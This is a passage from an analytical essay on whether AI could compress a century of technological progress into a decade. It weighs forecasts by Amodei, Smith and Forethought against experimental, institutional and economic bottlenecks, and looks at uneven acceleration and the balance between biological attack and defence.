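Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic and a former biologist, bases his forecast largely on new methods of this kind. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he proposes thinking about the "marginal returns to intelligence", or how much being smarter helps with a given task and what else becomes scarce when intelligence is plentiful. He compares this to an air force, where hiring more pilots does little good once the planes run out. His list of possible limits includes the speed of the outside world, missing data, systems too chaotic to predict, rules and habits, and the laws of physics.

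In Jones's model, making the machines used in research 1% more productive speeds up progress by 1% times their share of the research budget. If machines account for half of the spending, making them 10% more productive speeds up progress by about 5%. As machines improve, the laboratory spends more of its budget on the work they can't do, so their share falls and each further improvement helps less. Their share rises again if they learn to do more kinds of task. In a laboratory science, teaching machines to run the equipment could therefore be much more valuable than making them even better at statistics.

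Amodei predicts that "powerful AI" would compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years. He defines powerful AI as millions of copies of a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, each working perhaps 10 to 100 times faster than a person. The model could direct robots or human staff as well as analyse data.

He argues that a small number of discoveries, about one a year, drive more than half of the progress in biology. Most are general methods for measuring or changing living things, such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR. He thinks more talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as often, because the same few people tend to make them and many could have come earlier. Biologists had known about the bacterial immune system behind CRISPR since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could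 use it to edit genes. He also thinks many of these discoveries don't depend on one another, so AI systems could pursue them at the same time.

CRISPR is a good example of a discovery delayed by the lack of an idea. But it's harder to count the equally promising ideas that would have failed than to see in hindsight that a discovery could have come earlier. Some researchers may also succeed repeatedly because early success brings them money, equipment and good students. A tenfold increase in discoveries like CRISPR would speed up overall progress tenfold only if the rest of biology kept up. If these discoveries drive half of the progress and the other half continues at its old pace, overall progress speeds up by a factor of 5.5. Amodei thinks the rest mostly follows from the big discoveries, which seems more plausible for laboratory biology than for testing treatments on patients.

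Amodei doesn't expect a hundredfold speed-up, because some experiments depend on earlier ones and take a fixed time. If a cure needed twelve rounds of animal experiments, one after another, and each lasted three months, it would take three years however clever the people designing them were. That would fit within his 5 to 10 years, but it would rule out a century of such progress in one year.

Amodei blames much of the slowness of clinical trials on drugs that barely work, so he worries about trials less than one might expect. He is partly right, because the number of patients a trial needs falls roughly with the square of the drug's effect. Testing a drug that works four times as well takes about a sixteenth as many patients. Amodei cites the COVID vaccines, which were very effective and took nine months to approve. But recruiting fewer patients doesn't shorten the time each one must be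 observed, and trials of a vaccine against a fast-spreading infection produce results unusually quickly.

Amodei's later essay on the risks, *The Adolescence of Technology*, repeats the 2024 definition of powerful AI. The period he forecasts starts only once such AI exists, so the slow pace of medicine since 2024 doesn't count against the forecast.

### Is theory the bottleneck?

In October 2026 the economist Noah Smith made a more general case for optimism on his blog, Noahpinion. Science alternates between theory and experiment, and he argues that AI will practically eliminate the wait for theory, or at least cut it by a factor of ten. His examples of that wait are the couple of years Max Planck needed to explain the light given off by hot objects, and the year or so Watson and Crick needed to work out the shape of DNA once the data existed.

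These examples show how little time theory sometimes takes. If getting the data took nine years and explaining them took one, instant theory would make the whole process only about 11% faster. Smith acknowledges that the theory part is typically short, but adds that physicists needed decades more to reach quantum theory as we know it. This supports his case less than it appears to, because physicists were also waiting for new experimental results during those decades. Faster theorising may help least in fundamental physics, the field best known for its theories, because it now has many theories and too few data to choose between them.

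Smith's other arguments are better. Training a human scientist takes decades, and universities that recruit more of them have to accept less able ones. He cites Ekerdt and Wu, who found that the growth of American research had lowered researchers' average ability by 37% to 53%. AI developers can create more researchers by building data centres, and each new copy of a model comes already trained on the literature. A method from one field may solve a problem in another, but few people know both fields well enough to notice. If such a discovery leads to a better experiment, the benefit goes well beyond the time saved on theory.

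He also acknowledges that AI has progressed more slowly on open-ended conceptual work, so people may remain a bottleneck there for a while. If so, experiments and good questions would be scarce, and AI would supply plenty of everything else.

### Limits of nature and limits of institutions

Some experiments are slow because cells take time to divide, animals take years to age, or wheat needs a growing season. Other delays come from trial rules, ethics committees, and agencies that take a year to decide on a grant. A parliament can change the rules and the funding, but not how fast organisms grow and age.

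Which kind of delay matters more depends on the disease. A heart-drug trial might need a year for funding and approval, a year and a half to recruit patients, five years of treatment, and a year for analysis and the regulator's review. If AI and political reform together removed every delay except the treatment, the trial would take five years instead of eight and a half, making it 1.7 times as fast. With the same delays, a trial of an antibiotic that works or fails within two weeks would take about three and a half years, almost all of which could in principle disappear. Reform would therefore help far more with infections than with heart disease or ageing.

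Recruiting patients falls partly into both groups. Nature determines how many people have a rare disease, while distance from a hospital and distrust of doctors reduce the number who volunteer. Tomašev and colleagues point out that AI could worsen the shortage by designing treatments for ever narrower groups of patients, which would leave fewer people eligible for each trial. But AI could also search medical records for suitable patients much faster than hospital staff do.

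Many of the rules that slow medical trials exist for good reasons. Doctors may assign patients to treatments at random only if experts are uncertain which treatment is better. A legislature could abolish that requirement, but doctors would then knowingly give some patients worse care. If a trusted AI model confidently predicted that a new drug was better, doctors might feel unable to give anyone the old one, even though nobody had tested the prediction. Other delays are easier to criticise. Amodei thinks regulators could arguably have approved the COVID vaccines in about two months instead of nine.

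Scientists can sometimes get around natural limits on the speed of experiments. Breeders already grow some crops under artificial light to fit several generations into a year, although they still need real seasons to learn how a new variety copes with drought. In ageing research, the most valuable invention might be a reliable measure of how fast a person is ageing, which could shorten a trial from decades to a year or two. But scientists would first have to check the measure against how long people live, which could itself take decades.

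### The bottleneck in AI research

AI research has slow experiments of its own, because testing an idea takes computing power and AI companies never have enough. Automated researchers run on the same chips, so a company that adds more of them has fewer chips left for experiments. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* concludes that if an automated researcher's ideas are no better than those of the best human researcher, a company should run no copies of it and use the chips to test the human's ideas. That seems too strong, since an automated researcher with ordinary ideas could still save chips by catching a bug before a large run. But a company that can test only a thousand ideas would gain little from having a million mediocre ones.

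Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity directly instead of using estimates from factories. They fitted two versions of the constant-elasticity formula to data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. The two versions gave conflicting results, so the most relevant data available don't settle whether computing power is a hard limit.

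More recent figures on Anthropic don't settle the question either. Its staff guess that AI makes them about 12 times as productive, while METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before. If thinking and experiments have equal weight and the number of experiments is fixed, 12 times the thinking would speed up progress 1.8 times at an elasticity of 0.5 and 2.5 times at 0.7. METR's estimate falls between these, which is surprisingly close to what the borrowed figure predicts, but a simpler explanation is that the staff overestimate their own productivity.

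Forethought's best reply is that AI researchers can reduce the computing power each experiment needs. When an algorithm becomes twice as efficient, a company can train twice as many models of the same ability on the same chips, and so run more experiments. The largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of chips, so developers can now run fewer experiments on that scale than they could ten years ago. Forethought argues that progress in algorithms would have slowed if, as a sceptic may claim, only experiments near that size counted.

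A better training algorithm can reduce the computing power needed to test the next one. Most laboratory sciences have no equivalent. A better understanding of mice may help a biologist choose her next experiment, but it doesn't make the mice age any faster. Even if computing power only mildly constrains AI research, slow experiments could still severely constrain biology.

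## What it would do to the pace of technological progress

AI could speed up some sciences a great deal and others hardly at all. Premise 4 holds if these gains add up to faster technological progress overall. Economists usually measure that progress by total factor productivity (TFP), how much an economy produces from a given amount of labour and equipment. If a bakery bakes 2% more bread with the same staff and ovens, its TFP has risen by 2%. The measure is crude, and some of the disagreement about AI is about whether it is the right one, but it lets economists write an equation that links research to progress.

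### The idea production function

That equation is the idea production function:

*g* = α × *S*^λ ÷ *A*^β

Here *g* is the yearly growth rate of technology, *A* is the level of technology, and α is a constant. *S* is research effort, the total thinking that people and AI systems devote to research, measured in human-researcher equivalents. The exponents β and λ represent two kinds of diminishing returns.

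β measures how much harder ideas become to find as technology advances. Forethought cites an estimate by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that the world's effective number of researchers rose about 20-fold between 1930 and 2020, while technology kept improving at roughly the same rate. The usual explanation is that people find the easy ideas first.

λ measures how much researchers get in each other's way when many work at once, mostly by duplicating work. If λ is 1, nothing is lost. At 0.75, the value Forethought uses, 100 times as many researchers make progress only about 32 times as fast.

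Forethought sets β at 2.4. Each time technology doubles, it then takes about nine times the research effort to keep it growing at the same rate. Both numbers are uncertain because economists have only one history to explain, in which research effort rose a lot and growth didn't, and either crowding or a shortage of easy ideas could explain it. Bloom's team assumed no crowding and put β at 3.1. Forethought gets 2.4 by assuming some crowding, with λ at 0.75.

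Forethought thinks λ may be closer to 1 for AI systems. It cites Ekerdt and Wu, who attribute about half of the apparent crowding to the fall in researchers' average ability. The thousandth copy of a model is as able as the first. (Trammell's worry that copies share the same biases points the other way.)

### A century in a decade

Forethought claims that research effort would have to rise about 600-fold over ten years for technology to advance as far as it normally would in a hundred. The calculation, from the paper's notes, goes like this:

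1. Research effort has been growing by about 4% a year. Technology grows steadily when *S*^λ rises exactly as fast as *A*^β, so it improves by 0.75 × 4% ÷ 2.4, or 1.25%, a year. Over a century, that makes it about 3.5 times as good.
2. To go ten times as fast, *S*^0.75 has to rise tenfold, so effort has to jump by a factor of 10^(1/0.75), or 21.5.
3. Ideas then become harder to find ten times as fast, so effort also has to grow ten times as fast, at 40% a year. Over ten years, this multiplies it by 29.
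4. Multiplying 21.5 by 29 gives about 620.

Step 3 is too generous. An ordinary century of 4% growth multiplies effort by about 50, and the fast decade has to overcome the same increase in difficulty. Using 50 instead of 29 gives about 1,100. Research effort is also unlikely to jump 21-fold all at once. If it grows smoothly from today's level, the early years add little and the later years have to make up for it.

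The smooth case has a neat solution. In this equation, technology's level depends only on how much research people have done so far, with each year's effort discounted for duplication. A decade therefore brings a century of progress if it contains as much discounted research as the century would have:

(e^(10*x*) − 1) ÷ *x* = (e^(100*k*) − 1) ÷ *k*

Here *k* is λ times the old growth rate of effort, and *x* is λ times the new one. With λ at 0.75 and effort growing by 4% a year, *k* is 0.03 and the right-hand side is 636, so the century would contain 636 years' worth of research at today's pace. Fitting that into ten years requires an *x* of about 0.59, so effort would have to more than double every year, rising about 2,700-fold over the decade. β cancels out because it would slow progress as much in the ordinary century as in the fast decade.

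The table gives the required increase for different assumptions.

| | Effort was growing 3.5% a year | Effort was growing 4% a year |
|---|---|---|
| No duplication (λ = 1) | About 600-fold | About 900-fold |
| Some duplication (λ = 0.75) | About 1,800-fold | About 2,700-fold |

The slower growth rate fits the 20-fold rise since 1930, which is about 3.4% a year. So 600 is a reasonable figure if duplication doesn't reduce research output, but with Forethought's own parameters it is too low by a factor of about four. This error matters much less here than it would in most forecasts, because Forethought expects research effort to grow by far more than any figure in the table.

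### How fast research effort could grow

In 2025 Forethought estimated that the amount of research AI systems could do was growing at least 25-fold a year. Each year, running a model of a given ability took about a tenth as much computing power as the year before, and the computing power available to run models grew 2.5-fold. Human research effort was growing by at most about 4% a year. As long as AI does little of the world's research, even 25-fold growth barely affects the total. But once AI contributes as much as all human researchers, the total grows almost as fast as AI's contribution. Forethought calls this point parity and thinks it is likely to come within two decades.

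It gives two scenarios for the ten years after parity:

| Yearly growth | Conservative | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power for training | None | 2-fold |
| Efficiency of AI algorithms | 2.5-fold | 5-fold |
| Computing power for running models | 2-fold | 2.5-fold |
| AI research effort | 5-fold | 25-fold |
| AI research effort over the decade | About ten million-fold | About 100 trillion-fold |

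In the conservative scenario, power shortages have stopped training runs from growing, and automated AI research doesn't feed on itself. Five-fold growth a year for ten years makes a total increase of about ten million-fold (Forethought's text gives ten billion-fold at one point). Forethought calculates that even this scenario would bring more than 300 years of ordinary progress. Solving the equation with the same parameters gives about 280, which is still far more than a century. The returns diminish steeply, since going from a 2,700-fold increase to a ten million-fold one adds less than two centuries.

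So far, the calculation treats research as pure thinking. Forethought's notes give a formula that roughly supports its tenfold allowance for experiments. The formula gives thinking a weight of 0.7, because labour accounts for about 70% of American research spending, and everything physical a weight of 0.3. If the physical part doesn't grow, the required increase in thinking is the original requirement raised to the power 1/0.7. This turns 620 into about 9,800 and 2,700 into about 80,000, so ten million would still be more than enough.

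This formula has an elasticity of substitution of 1, so it puts no ceiling on the pace of progress. But if the actual elasticity is lower and the ceiling is below ten times today's pace, no amount of thinking can produce a century of progress in a decade.

Forethought also considers a formula, suggested by Trammell, in which extra researchers soon run out of work they can do in parallel. Each tenfold increase in effort then adds the same amount to the growth rate. A ten-million-fold increase makes technology grow about 13 times as fast, even if ideas never get harder to find. Forethought concedes that if ideas do get harder to find, the case for a century of progress in a decade is no longer clear. The claim can therefore hold even if its parameters are far off, but it depends on the form of the equation. Economists can't say which form is right because they have no data on what happens when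 research effort grows a thousandfold.

### The software feedback loop

Forethought's aggressive scenario also assumes a software feedback loop, in which AI repeatedly improves its own software. Almost any useful invention speeds up its own improvement a little. The Xerox 914 photocopier of 1959, for example, saved Xerox's engineers time when they designed the next copier, but that loop was far too weak to cause runaway progress in photocopiers.

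For progress in AI software to accelerate, each improvement has to speed up research enough to outweigh the extra difficulty of finding the next one. Suppose a company doubles its software's efficiency, so that it can run twice as many automated researchers on the same chips. Progress accelerates if these researchers find the next doubling faster than their predecessors found the last.

Small differences in the strength of this loop greatly change the pace of progress. Suppose the first doubling takes a year and each later one takes 71% as long as the one before. Any number of doublings then fits into about three and a half years, which is why economists call this kind of growth a singularity. Real software would hit some limit first. If each doubling instead takes 1.41 times as long as the one before, ten doublings take about 75 years.

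Forethought estimates a roughly even chance that a software feedback loop would produce accelerating progress. Past research in several areas of software suggests that doubling research effort more than doubles performance. There also seems to be a lot of room for improvement, since by one rough measure people learn about 100,000 times more efficiently than language models.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, try to measure the loop. They multiply three numbers, and progress accelerates without any growth in staff or chips if the product is above 1:

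- the return to research, meaning how much more efficient AI algorithms become for each 1% increase in research effort
- how much a more capable model adds to research effort
- how much more capable models become when algorithms improve

On one measure of algorithmic efficiency, training a model to match GPT-2 takes about 700 times less computing power in 2026 than it did in 2019.

The first number, the return to research, is roughly the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Published estimates of efficiency growth range from 1.5-fold a year, for training small models, to tenfold. If research effort triples every year, the return is about 0.4 at the low end and 2.1 at the high end, a difference that could by itself determine the result. AI companies also publish nothing about how much computing power their automated researchers use.

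The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from many benchmarks. From the data they have, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the loop would sustain itself if each one-point rise on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. Reports of how much AI helps engineers suggest that the gain has been about 9% per point since coding agents appeared. At that rate, a ten-point rise would make research about 2.4 times as productive, but it would have to make research four times as productive for the loop to sustain itself. They conclude that present loops are too weak to sustain themselves, though the loops seem to be getting stronger.

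A loop below the threshold can still make progress much faster. On these figures the product is about 9/15, or 0.6. In the long run, a loop of that strength makes progress 1/(1 − 0.6), or 2.5, times as fast as it would be with people and chips alone. If staff and chips stopped growing, progress would gradually slow. METR's finding that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before therefore doesn't prove that AI research can sustain its own acceleration. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) makes a similar point using a number modelled on the reproduction number of an epidemic. It adds that a loop can cross the threshold before anyone notices progress speeding up.

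Even a self-sustaining loop might not last. Cunningham and colleagues consider a case in which training involves two processes and AI can improve only one. If each uses half the computing power, cutting one's use to zero doubles overall efficiency, and then the gains stop. They call this a growth spurt. It seems most likely if AI is good at improvements that are easy to check, such as making code run faster, and poor at inventing new model designs.

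They also separate "narrow" capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from "broad" ones, which are useful in the rest of the economy. Only the narrow ones feed the loop. AI systems could therefore keep getting better at making AI software efficient while improving much more slowly at everything else, and the pace of technology as a whole would hardly change. In that case premise 1 would be true but premise 2 would be false, which would leave very little to add up in premise 4.

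In a METR research note, two team members describe their calibration as very loose and a first draft. They don't think the evidence for any particular bottleneck is overwhelming, and they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

AI researchers in general have been divided for years about how automation would affect the pace of technological progress. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a survey that asked what would happen after machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median respondent gave a 20% chance that technological progress would be dramatically faster within two years, and an 80% chance within thirty. These answers had barely changed since 2016.

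### The average field and the slowest one

Fields that depend on slow experiments will lag behind, but Forethought argues that overall progress depends on the average field rather than the slowest. It says there could be a century of progress in a decade if mathematics, computer science, theoretical economics and simulation-heavy parts of biology moved fast enough, even if medicine and particle physics stood still.

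Fast fields can raise the average pace of progress even if other fields don't speed up, but many technologies need advances in several fields. Suppose there are ten equally important fields, and five go 20 times as fast while the other five don't speed up. The average field goes 10.5 times as fast, which is enough for a century of progress in a decade. But a product that needs one new advance from each of three different fields, chosen at random, arrives 20 times sooner only if all three are fast fields. The chance of that is one in twelve, so most such products would still have to wait for a slow field.

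A fusion power station, for example, needs software that keeps an extremely hot gas under control and wall materials that survive years of bombardment by neutrons. An AI system might perfect the control software in simulation within weeks, but if the wall materials need eight years of testing, the station will still take at least that long.

Engineers could change the design, though. They might build walls that operators replace every year instead of waiting for a material that lasts ten. With AI doing the analysis, they could examine thousands of designs and pick one that avoids the slow field. The slowest field therefore limits progress less than it first appears to, but some products have no such alternative, such as a drug for heart disease, which has to be safe in people with heart disease.

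The average also changes as fields speed up, because a sector can shrink when it becomes more productive, as Forethought acknowledges in a note. Farming is the classic case, since people don't eat ten times as much when food becomes ten times cheaper. American agriculture now makes up less than 1% of national output. Suppose a household spends half its money on things that AI makes 100 times cheaper and half on things it can't improve. If the household keeps buying the same things, its costs fall by about half. Making the cheap half another 100 times cheaper would save less than 1% of the original budget. Progress in the fast sectors could therefore continue rapidly with little further effect on what people can afford.

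New products weaken this objection. When computing became cheap, households found a huge number of other uses for it instead of doing the same sums for less money. Premise 4 depends on whether gains in the fast fields reach the slow ones.

### When one field speeds up another

In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model an economy where progress in one research sector makes research in others more productive. Better AI software can help chip designers, for example, and better chips can run more AI. In the model, higher output also pays for more research, which raises output further. Cunningham and colleagues point out that this loop already operates inside AI companies, which use the revenue from better models to buy more chips.

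Growth becomes explosive if the technological and economic feedback loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. Economists check this with a grid in which each entry is the percentage by which new improvements in one technology speed up when another becomes 1% better. Growth accelerates if the grid's largest eigenvalue, which measures how strongly the whole network amplifies itself, is above 1.

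This is easier to see with only two sectors and some invented numbers. Suppose that when AI software gets 1% better, new software improvements arrive 0.8% faster. They would have to arrive 1% faster for software to keep growing at a constant rate, so software is 0.2 percentage points short. When chips get 1% better, new chip improvements arrive only 0.4% faster, which leaves chips 0.6 points short. On its own, each sector's growth would slow down.

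Improvements in chips and software may also speed each other up. If a 1% improvement in chips speeds up software improvements by 0.3%, software can keep its pace as long as chips improve at least two-thirds as fast as software. If a 1% improvement in software speeds up chip improvements by 0.5%, chips can keep improving five-sixths as fast as software. Because five-sixths is more than the required two-thirds, both accelerate.

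If software helps chips by only 0.3%, chips can improve just half as fast as software, which is too slow, so both slow down. In general, two sectors that would slow down on their own accelerate together when the product of their spillovers is larger than the product of their shortfalls. Here the product of the shortfalls is 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12, while the product of the spillovers is 0.15 in the first case and 0.09 in the second.

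If AI has no effect on chip research, one spillover is zero, so the product of the spillovers is also zero. Software progress then has to sustain itself, even if better chips would have helped it a lot. A little automation outside AI research can therefore matter a great deal. In a simulation calibrated to trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues find that fully automating software research, together with 5% automation in other sectors, leads to a singularity within six years.

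Five per cent is a low bar, given how much reading and coding AI systems already do in laboratories. Full automation of software research is the demanding assumption. The result doesn't cover the case where companies automate AI research and nothing else. Growth would then depend mostly on software's own feedback loop, which Cunningham and colleagues estimate is still too weak.

Davidson and colleagues also report that bottlenecks don't overturn their result if automation spreads to new tasks fast enough. That speed is plausible for tasks that are slow because humans do them, but less so when the slow step is a five-year course of treatment. The model is much better evidence that sectors can strengthen each other than that growth will become explosive by a particular date.

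### How much growth comes from research

Erdil and Barnett object that research matters less to the economy than people assume. They estimate that research and development accounts for only about 20% of the growth in American labour productivity (output per hour of work) since 1988. The rest comes from other sources, such as more equipment per worker. They expect AI to create most of its economic value by doing ordinary work of all kinds.

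If research accounts for only a small share of productivity growth, even a huge acceleration in research would have a fairly modest direct effect. Suppose labour productivity grows by 2% a year, of which research contributes 0.4 percentage points. If research went ten times as fast and nothing else changed, its contribution would rise to 4 points and total growth to 5.6%. That would be extraordinary for a rich country, but it's less than three times the old rate. After ten years, workers would produce about 72% more per hour instead of 22% more.

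One reply is that growth accounting credits each gain to its immediate source. When a company gives its clerks computers, the accounts record more equipment per worker, but the company had a reason to invest only because somebody had invented the computer. Without new inventions, it could have bought each clerk a second typewriter, which wouldn't have helped much. In the growth models behind the idea production function, most investment eventually adds little in the same way, and only new ideas keep output per person rising. Faster research would therefore also raise the part of growth that the accounts credit to equipment, though with a delay, because companies take years to replace what they have.

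Official research spending also leaves out a lot of invention. When a factory manager finds a better way to arrange the machines, for example, the work probably isn't counted as research. AI could help find such improvements too. These would come from AI doing the factory's ordinary work, which supports Erdil and Barnett in one respect.

Another reply is that economic value and technological change are different measures. A vaccine that ends a disease may add little to national output, or even reduce it if hospitals had earned a lot from treating patients. Nuclear weapons transformed international politics without making workers noticeably more productive. Conversely, AI could add trillions of dollars to the economy by answering emails and processing invoices, with no new technology beyond the AI itself. So even if Erdil and Barnett are right that most of AI's value will come from ordinary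 work, AI could still bring a great deal of new technology.

But this defense of Forethought's forecast also casts doubt on the 600-fold requirement. Forethought measures its century of progress by TFP growth, and economists estimated β from economic data. If TFP is a poor measure of technology, the 600-fold figure is a poor guide to how much research a century of inventions would take. The true requirement could be higher or lower.

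Erdil and Barnett's figure is also an average over a period when research effort grew slowly and people did nearly all of it. Like the estimates of how easily thinking can replace experiments, it describes small changes from present conditions. It is good evidence that doubling research spending next year wouldn't double growth, but weaker evidence about an economy in which research effort has grown a million-fold, or one in which AI also does the ordinary work.

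### Three cases

Forecasts often differ because people have different amounts of automation in mind. This table compares three.

| | Only AI research | All research done on computers | All research and physical labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| What AI does | Designs, trains and tests AI models | The thinking in every science, while people do the physical work | The thinking, the laboratory work, and the building of laboratories and factories |
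| What feeds back | Better AI software | Better software, chip designs and scientific methods | All of these, plus more robots, factories and power stations |
| Main limits | Computing power for experiments, and whether narrow skills become broad | Experiments, equipment and skilled hands | Experiments that take a fixed time, raw materials, energy and law |
| Likely effect on technology as a whole | Small at first, unless AI skills reach other fields | Large, and a century in a decade if thinking can replace enough experiments | Larger still, with growth that might keep accelerating for some time |

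The direct effect of automating only AI research could be small because AI software is one technology among many. If it accounted for 2% of technological progress and went 20 times as fast, overall progress would be 38% faster. Any further speedup would have to come from its effects on other fields. The same automated researchers might work on chemistry, or build models for chemists, in which case the pace could move from the first column to the second within months. The pace therefore depends heavily on premise 2.

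The move from the second column to the third depends on robots. Forethought argues that once robots can replace almost all skilled manual labour, factories could build more factories without waiting for workers, and output might double every few years or even months. In one of its examples, the stock of automated factories could double every two years if every factory made more factories. If only three-quarters did, the stock would grow by 75% every two years and double about every two and a half years.

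Its other example is the return on a single robot. A robot running almost around the clock works about five times as many hours as an employee, so in a $50,000 job it would do $250,000 worth of work a year. If it costs $100,000 to buy and $25,000 a year to run, it would pay for itself in under six months. Its owner could then buy a second robot, so the number of robots could double about twice a year.

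That calculation uses today's wages, which is reasonable for the first robots. But wages for manual work would fall as robots became common, so the hundred-millionth robot would earn far less than the first. Owners would keep buying robots only while there was enough useful work for them to do. Some of that work would be building and running laboratories, which would let scientists carry out many more experiments at once.

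## Which kinds of progress would speed up most

If AI speeds up some fields much more than others, it will change the mix of inventions as well as how quickly they arrive. If two fields produce equal numbers of discoveries today, and AI makes one 20 times as fast and the other 1.5 times as fast, the faster field will produce 93% of their combined discoveries. In five years it will do a century's worth of work at today's pace, while the other does seven and a half years' worth. If the fast field designs new chemicals and the slow one studies what chemicals do to people over decades, industry could have a huge range of new compounds and know very little about which of them cause cancer.

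Progress would speed up most in fields where trials are cheap and machines can score the results, and the people who have to decide what to do with the discoveries would mostly be unable to keep up.

### The lag of laws and institutions

In Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse expect "asymmetric acceleration", in which technology speeds up while people and many institutions keep their old pace. They compare this to living through the inventions of the past century with everyone awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. They point out that a perfectly even speed-up wouldn't change the course of history, because if people also argued, voted and changed their minds ten times as fast, the same events would happen in a tenth of the time.

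"Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" describes a thought experiment in which the century from 1925 is compressed into ten years. The Manhattan Project starts in October 1926, and the first atomic bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours instead of 13 days. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that if he and the others had been forced to decide within 24 hours, they would probably have chosen a very different and much riskier course.

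Lawmaking has the same problem on a longer timescale. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, and the law entered into force in August 2024. ChatGPT came out in between, so legislators had to add rules for a kind of model the first draft barely covered. If technology had moved ten times as fast, those 40 months would have contained 33 years of change at the ordinary pace.

Institutions can act quickly in an emergency. In March 2020, the US Congress passed a relief package of about $2 trillion within weeks of the first COVID lockdowns. But Congress moved quickly because the damage was already visible, and legislators rarely act that fast on a danger that is only forecast. Forethought thinks AI advisers could help people make better decisions quickly, although human brains and official timetables would still limit the speed.

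The lag also affects some technologies much more than others. If institutions stayed slow, they would hold back new drugs and nuclear reactors, which have to wait for regulators' approval, but they would do little to delay weapons developed in secret or most software, which can be sold without permission.

### From an equation to a battery

Research on a better battery might start fast, in software, and then slow down. Chemists predict whether a new material will hold together by solving approximate versions of the equations that govern electrons. An automated AI researcher could look for a better approximation and score each attempt against slower, more exact calculations, so it could try thousands a day. This fast stage ends when the errors in those reference calculations start to matter, because only measurements of real materials can then show which method is right.

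The design stage uses the improved software to search for materials. Chemists can already predict millions of new crystal structures by computer, as Tomašev and colleagues note. But even when a crystal is predicted to be stable, somebody has to find the ingredients and temperatures that produce it, and then establish that the resulting powder is the right material. The dispute about the A-Lab was over this last step.

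Suppose the software proposes 10,000 promising materials a week and the laboratory can make 100. After a year, 99% of the proposals would still be untested. As with the yeast hypotheses at Chalmers, a better way of choosing among them would help far more than a longer list, and so would a second set of ovens. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want AI agents to be "cost-aware" and weigh an experiment's cost against what it is likely to achieve. Human scientists do this in an ordinary laboratory, but a highly autonomous system would have to do it itself.

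Testing is slower still. If a battery has to survive 2,000 charges and engineers can charge and drain it three times a day, the test takes 22 months. They can test many batteries side by side and speed up ageing with heat, but heat may set off reactions that would never happen in a customer's car.

Then a company has to make the material by the tonne, which may require a pilot plant, a factory, several permits and perhaps a mine. Some of the elements that industry needs come from very few places, so supply is a political as well as a technical matter. The company also knows that the software will have found something better by the time its factory opens. It might build anyway for fear of its competitors, but if it waits for the better design, it will further delay production, which is already the slowest stage.

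For the first few years, there would be many more programs, papers and proposed materials, but batteries would change little. Robots could eventually speed up the later stages of development, but Forethought expects this to start fairly gradually because people would have to help build the first capable robots.

In *Reckoning with the future; and a singularity story*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) predicts a similar order of events, with dates. He expects AI to be good enough at biology by November 2026 to matter both for science and for the risk of biological weapons. He then expects a team of people and AI to make a Nobel-worthy discovery by April 2027, and two-legged robots to start doing useful work alongside tradespeople in April 2028. AI systems that design their own successors come last, in December 2028. He gives no calculation for these dates, but if his order is right,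 other sciences would change a good deal before anyone had fully automated AI research.

### Changing the order of arrival

In 2002 the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a policy he called differential technological development. It means trying to slow down dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that protect people from natural disasters or from other technologies. Someone who thinks that people will eventually invent everything possible can still care a great deal whether protective technologies arrive before the dangerous ones.

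Carrying out the policy requires recognising protective technologies before they exist and changing how fast they arrive, neither of which is easy. A model that predicts how proteins behave could help a chemist design a medicine or help someone design a toxin.

AI could speed up the design of both harmful biological agents and the vaccines against them, but faster design would do little to get vaccines to people sooner. Moderna settled on the design of its COVID vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, but the first COVID vaccinations outside trials in Britain and the United States came in December. Instant design would have saved less than a week of those eleven months.

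An attacker can skip most of the steps that took up the rest of the year. He doesn't need a regulator's approval or evidence that his product is safe, and he only has to succeed once. The vaccine's makers have to test it on thousands of healthy people, manufacture billions of doses and persuade the public to take them. Forethought adds that rapid technological progress would make gene synthesis cheaper and reduce the expertise an attacker needs. If AI mainly removes the need for human thinking, it removes a larger share of the attacker's work than of the defender's.

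Attack is harder than this argument suggests. An attacker with a design must still make the biological agent and test whether it works, with the usual delays and failures of laboratory biology. In the randomised trial by Hong and colleagues, mid-2025 chatbots didn't make most novices competent at laboratory work. But a government weapons programme with trained staff would face fewer obstacles, and better laboratory robots could gradually remove some of this protection.

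Defenders can also prepare long before an attack. Forethought recommends stockpiling protective equipment, monitoring for new pathogens and installing far-UVC lamps, which use a kind of ultraviolet light to kill germs in indoor air. None of these measures requires knowing what the next pathogen will be. For example, a good mask can protect its wearer even from a germ that nobody has designed yet. Vaccine makers can do some of their slow work early by building factories and testing their general method on related viruses.

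Timing matters because most of this work is physical, and AI can't do it just by thinking faster. Suppose it takes six years to install the lamps and fill the stockpiles, and dangerous designs become practical in four. A country that starts now is exposed for two years, while one that waits three years to be sure of the danger is exposed for five.

Uneven progress needn't favour the attacker, as the reply says, but that depends on governments paying for protection against something that may never happen, and their record on this is poor. The United States used up much of its mask stockpile in the 2009 flu pandemic and hadn't properly replaced it when COVID arrived. People have tended to spend more on safety as they get richer, and Forethought hopes they will continue to, but it still expects a technology explosion to raise the yearly risk of a global catastrophe significantly for many years.

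The balance between attack and defence is different for other weapons. Forethought says that a swarm of drones currently costs much less to build than to defend against. In software, defenders can use AI to find flaws in their code before releasing it, and can send a fix to millions of machines in a day, though some equipment, such as old hospital scanners, may go years without an update. Uneven acceleration is most dangerous where defence depends on slow physical steps and attack mostly doesn't.

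### What AI has done to research so far

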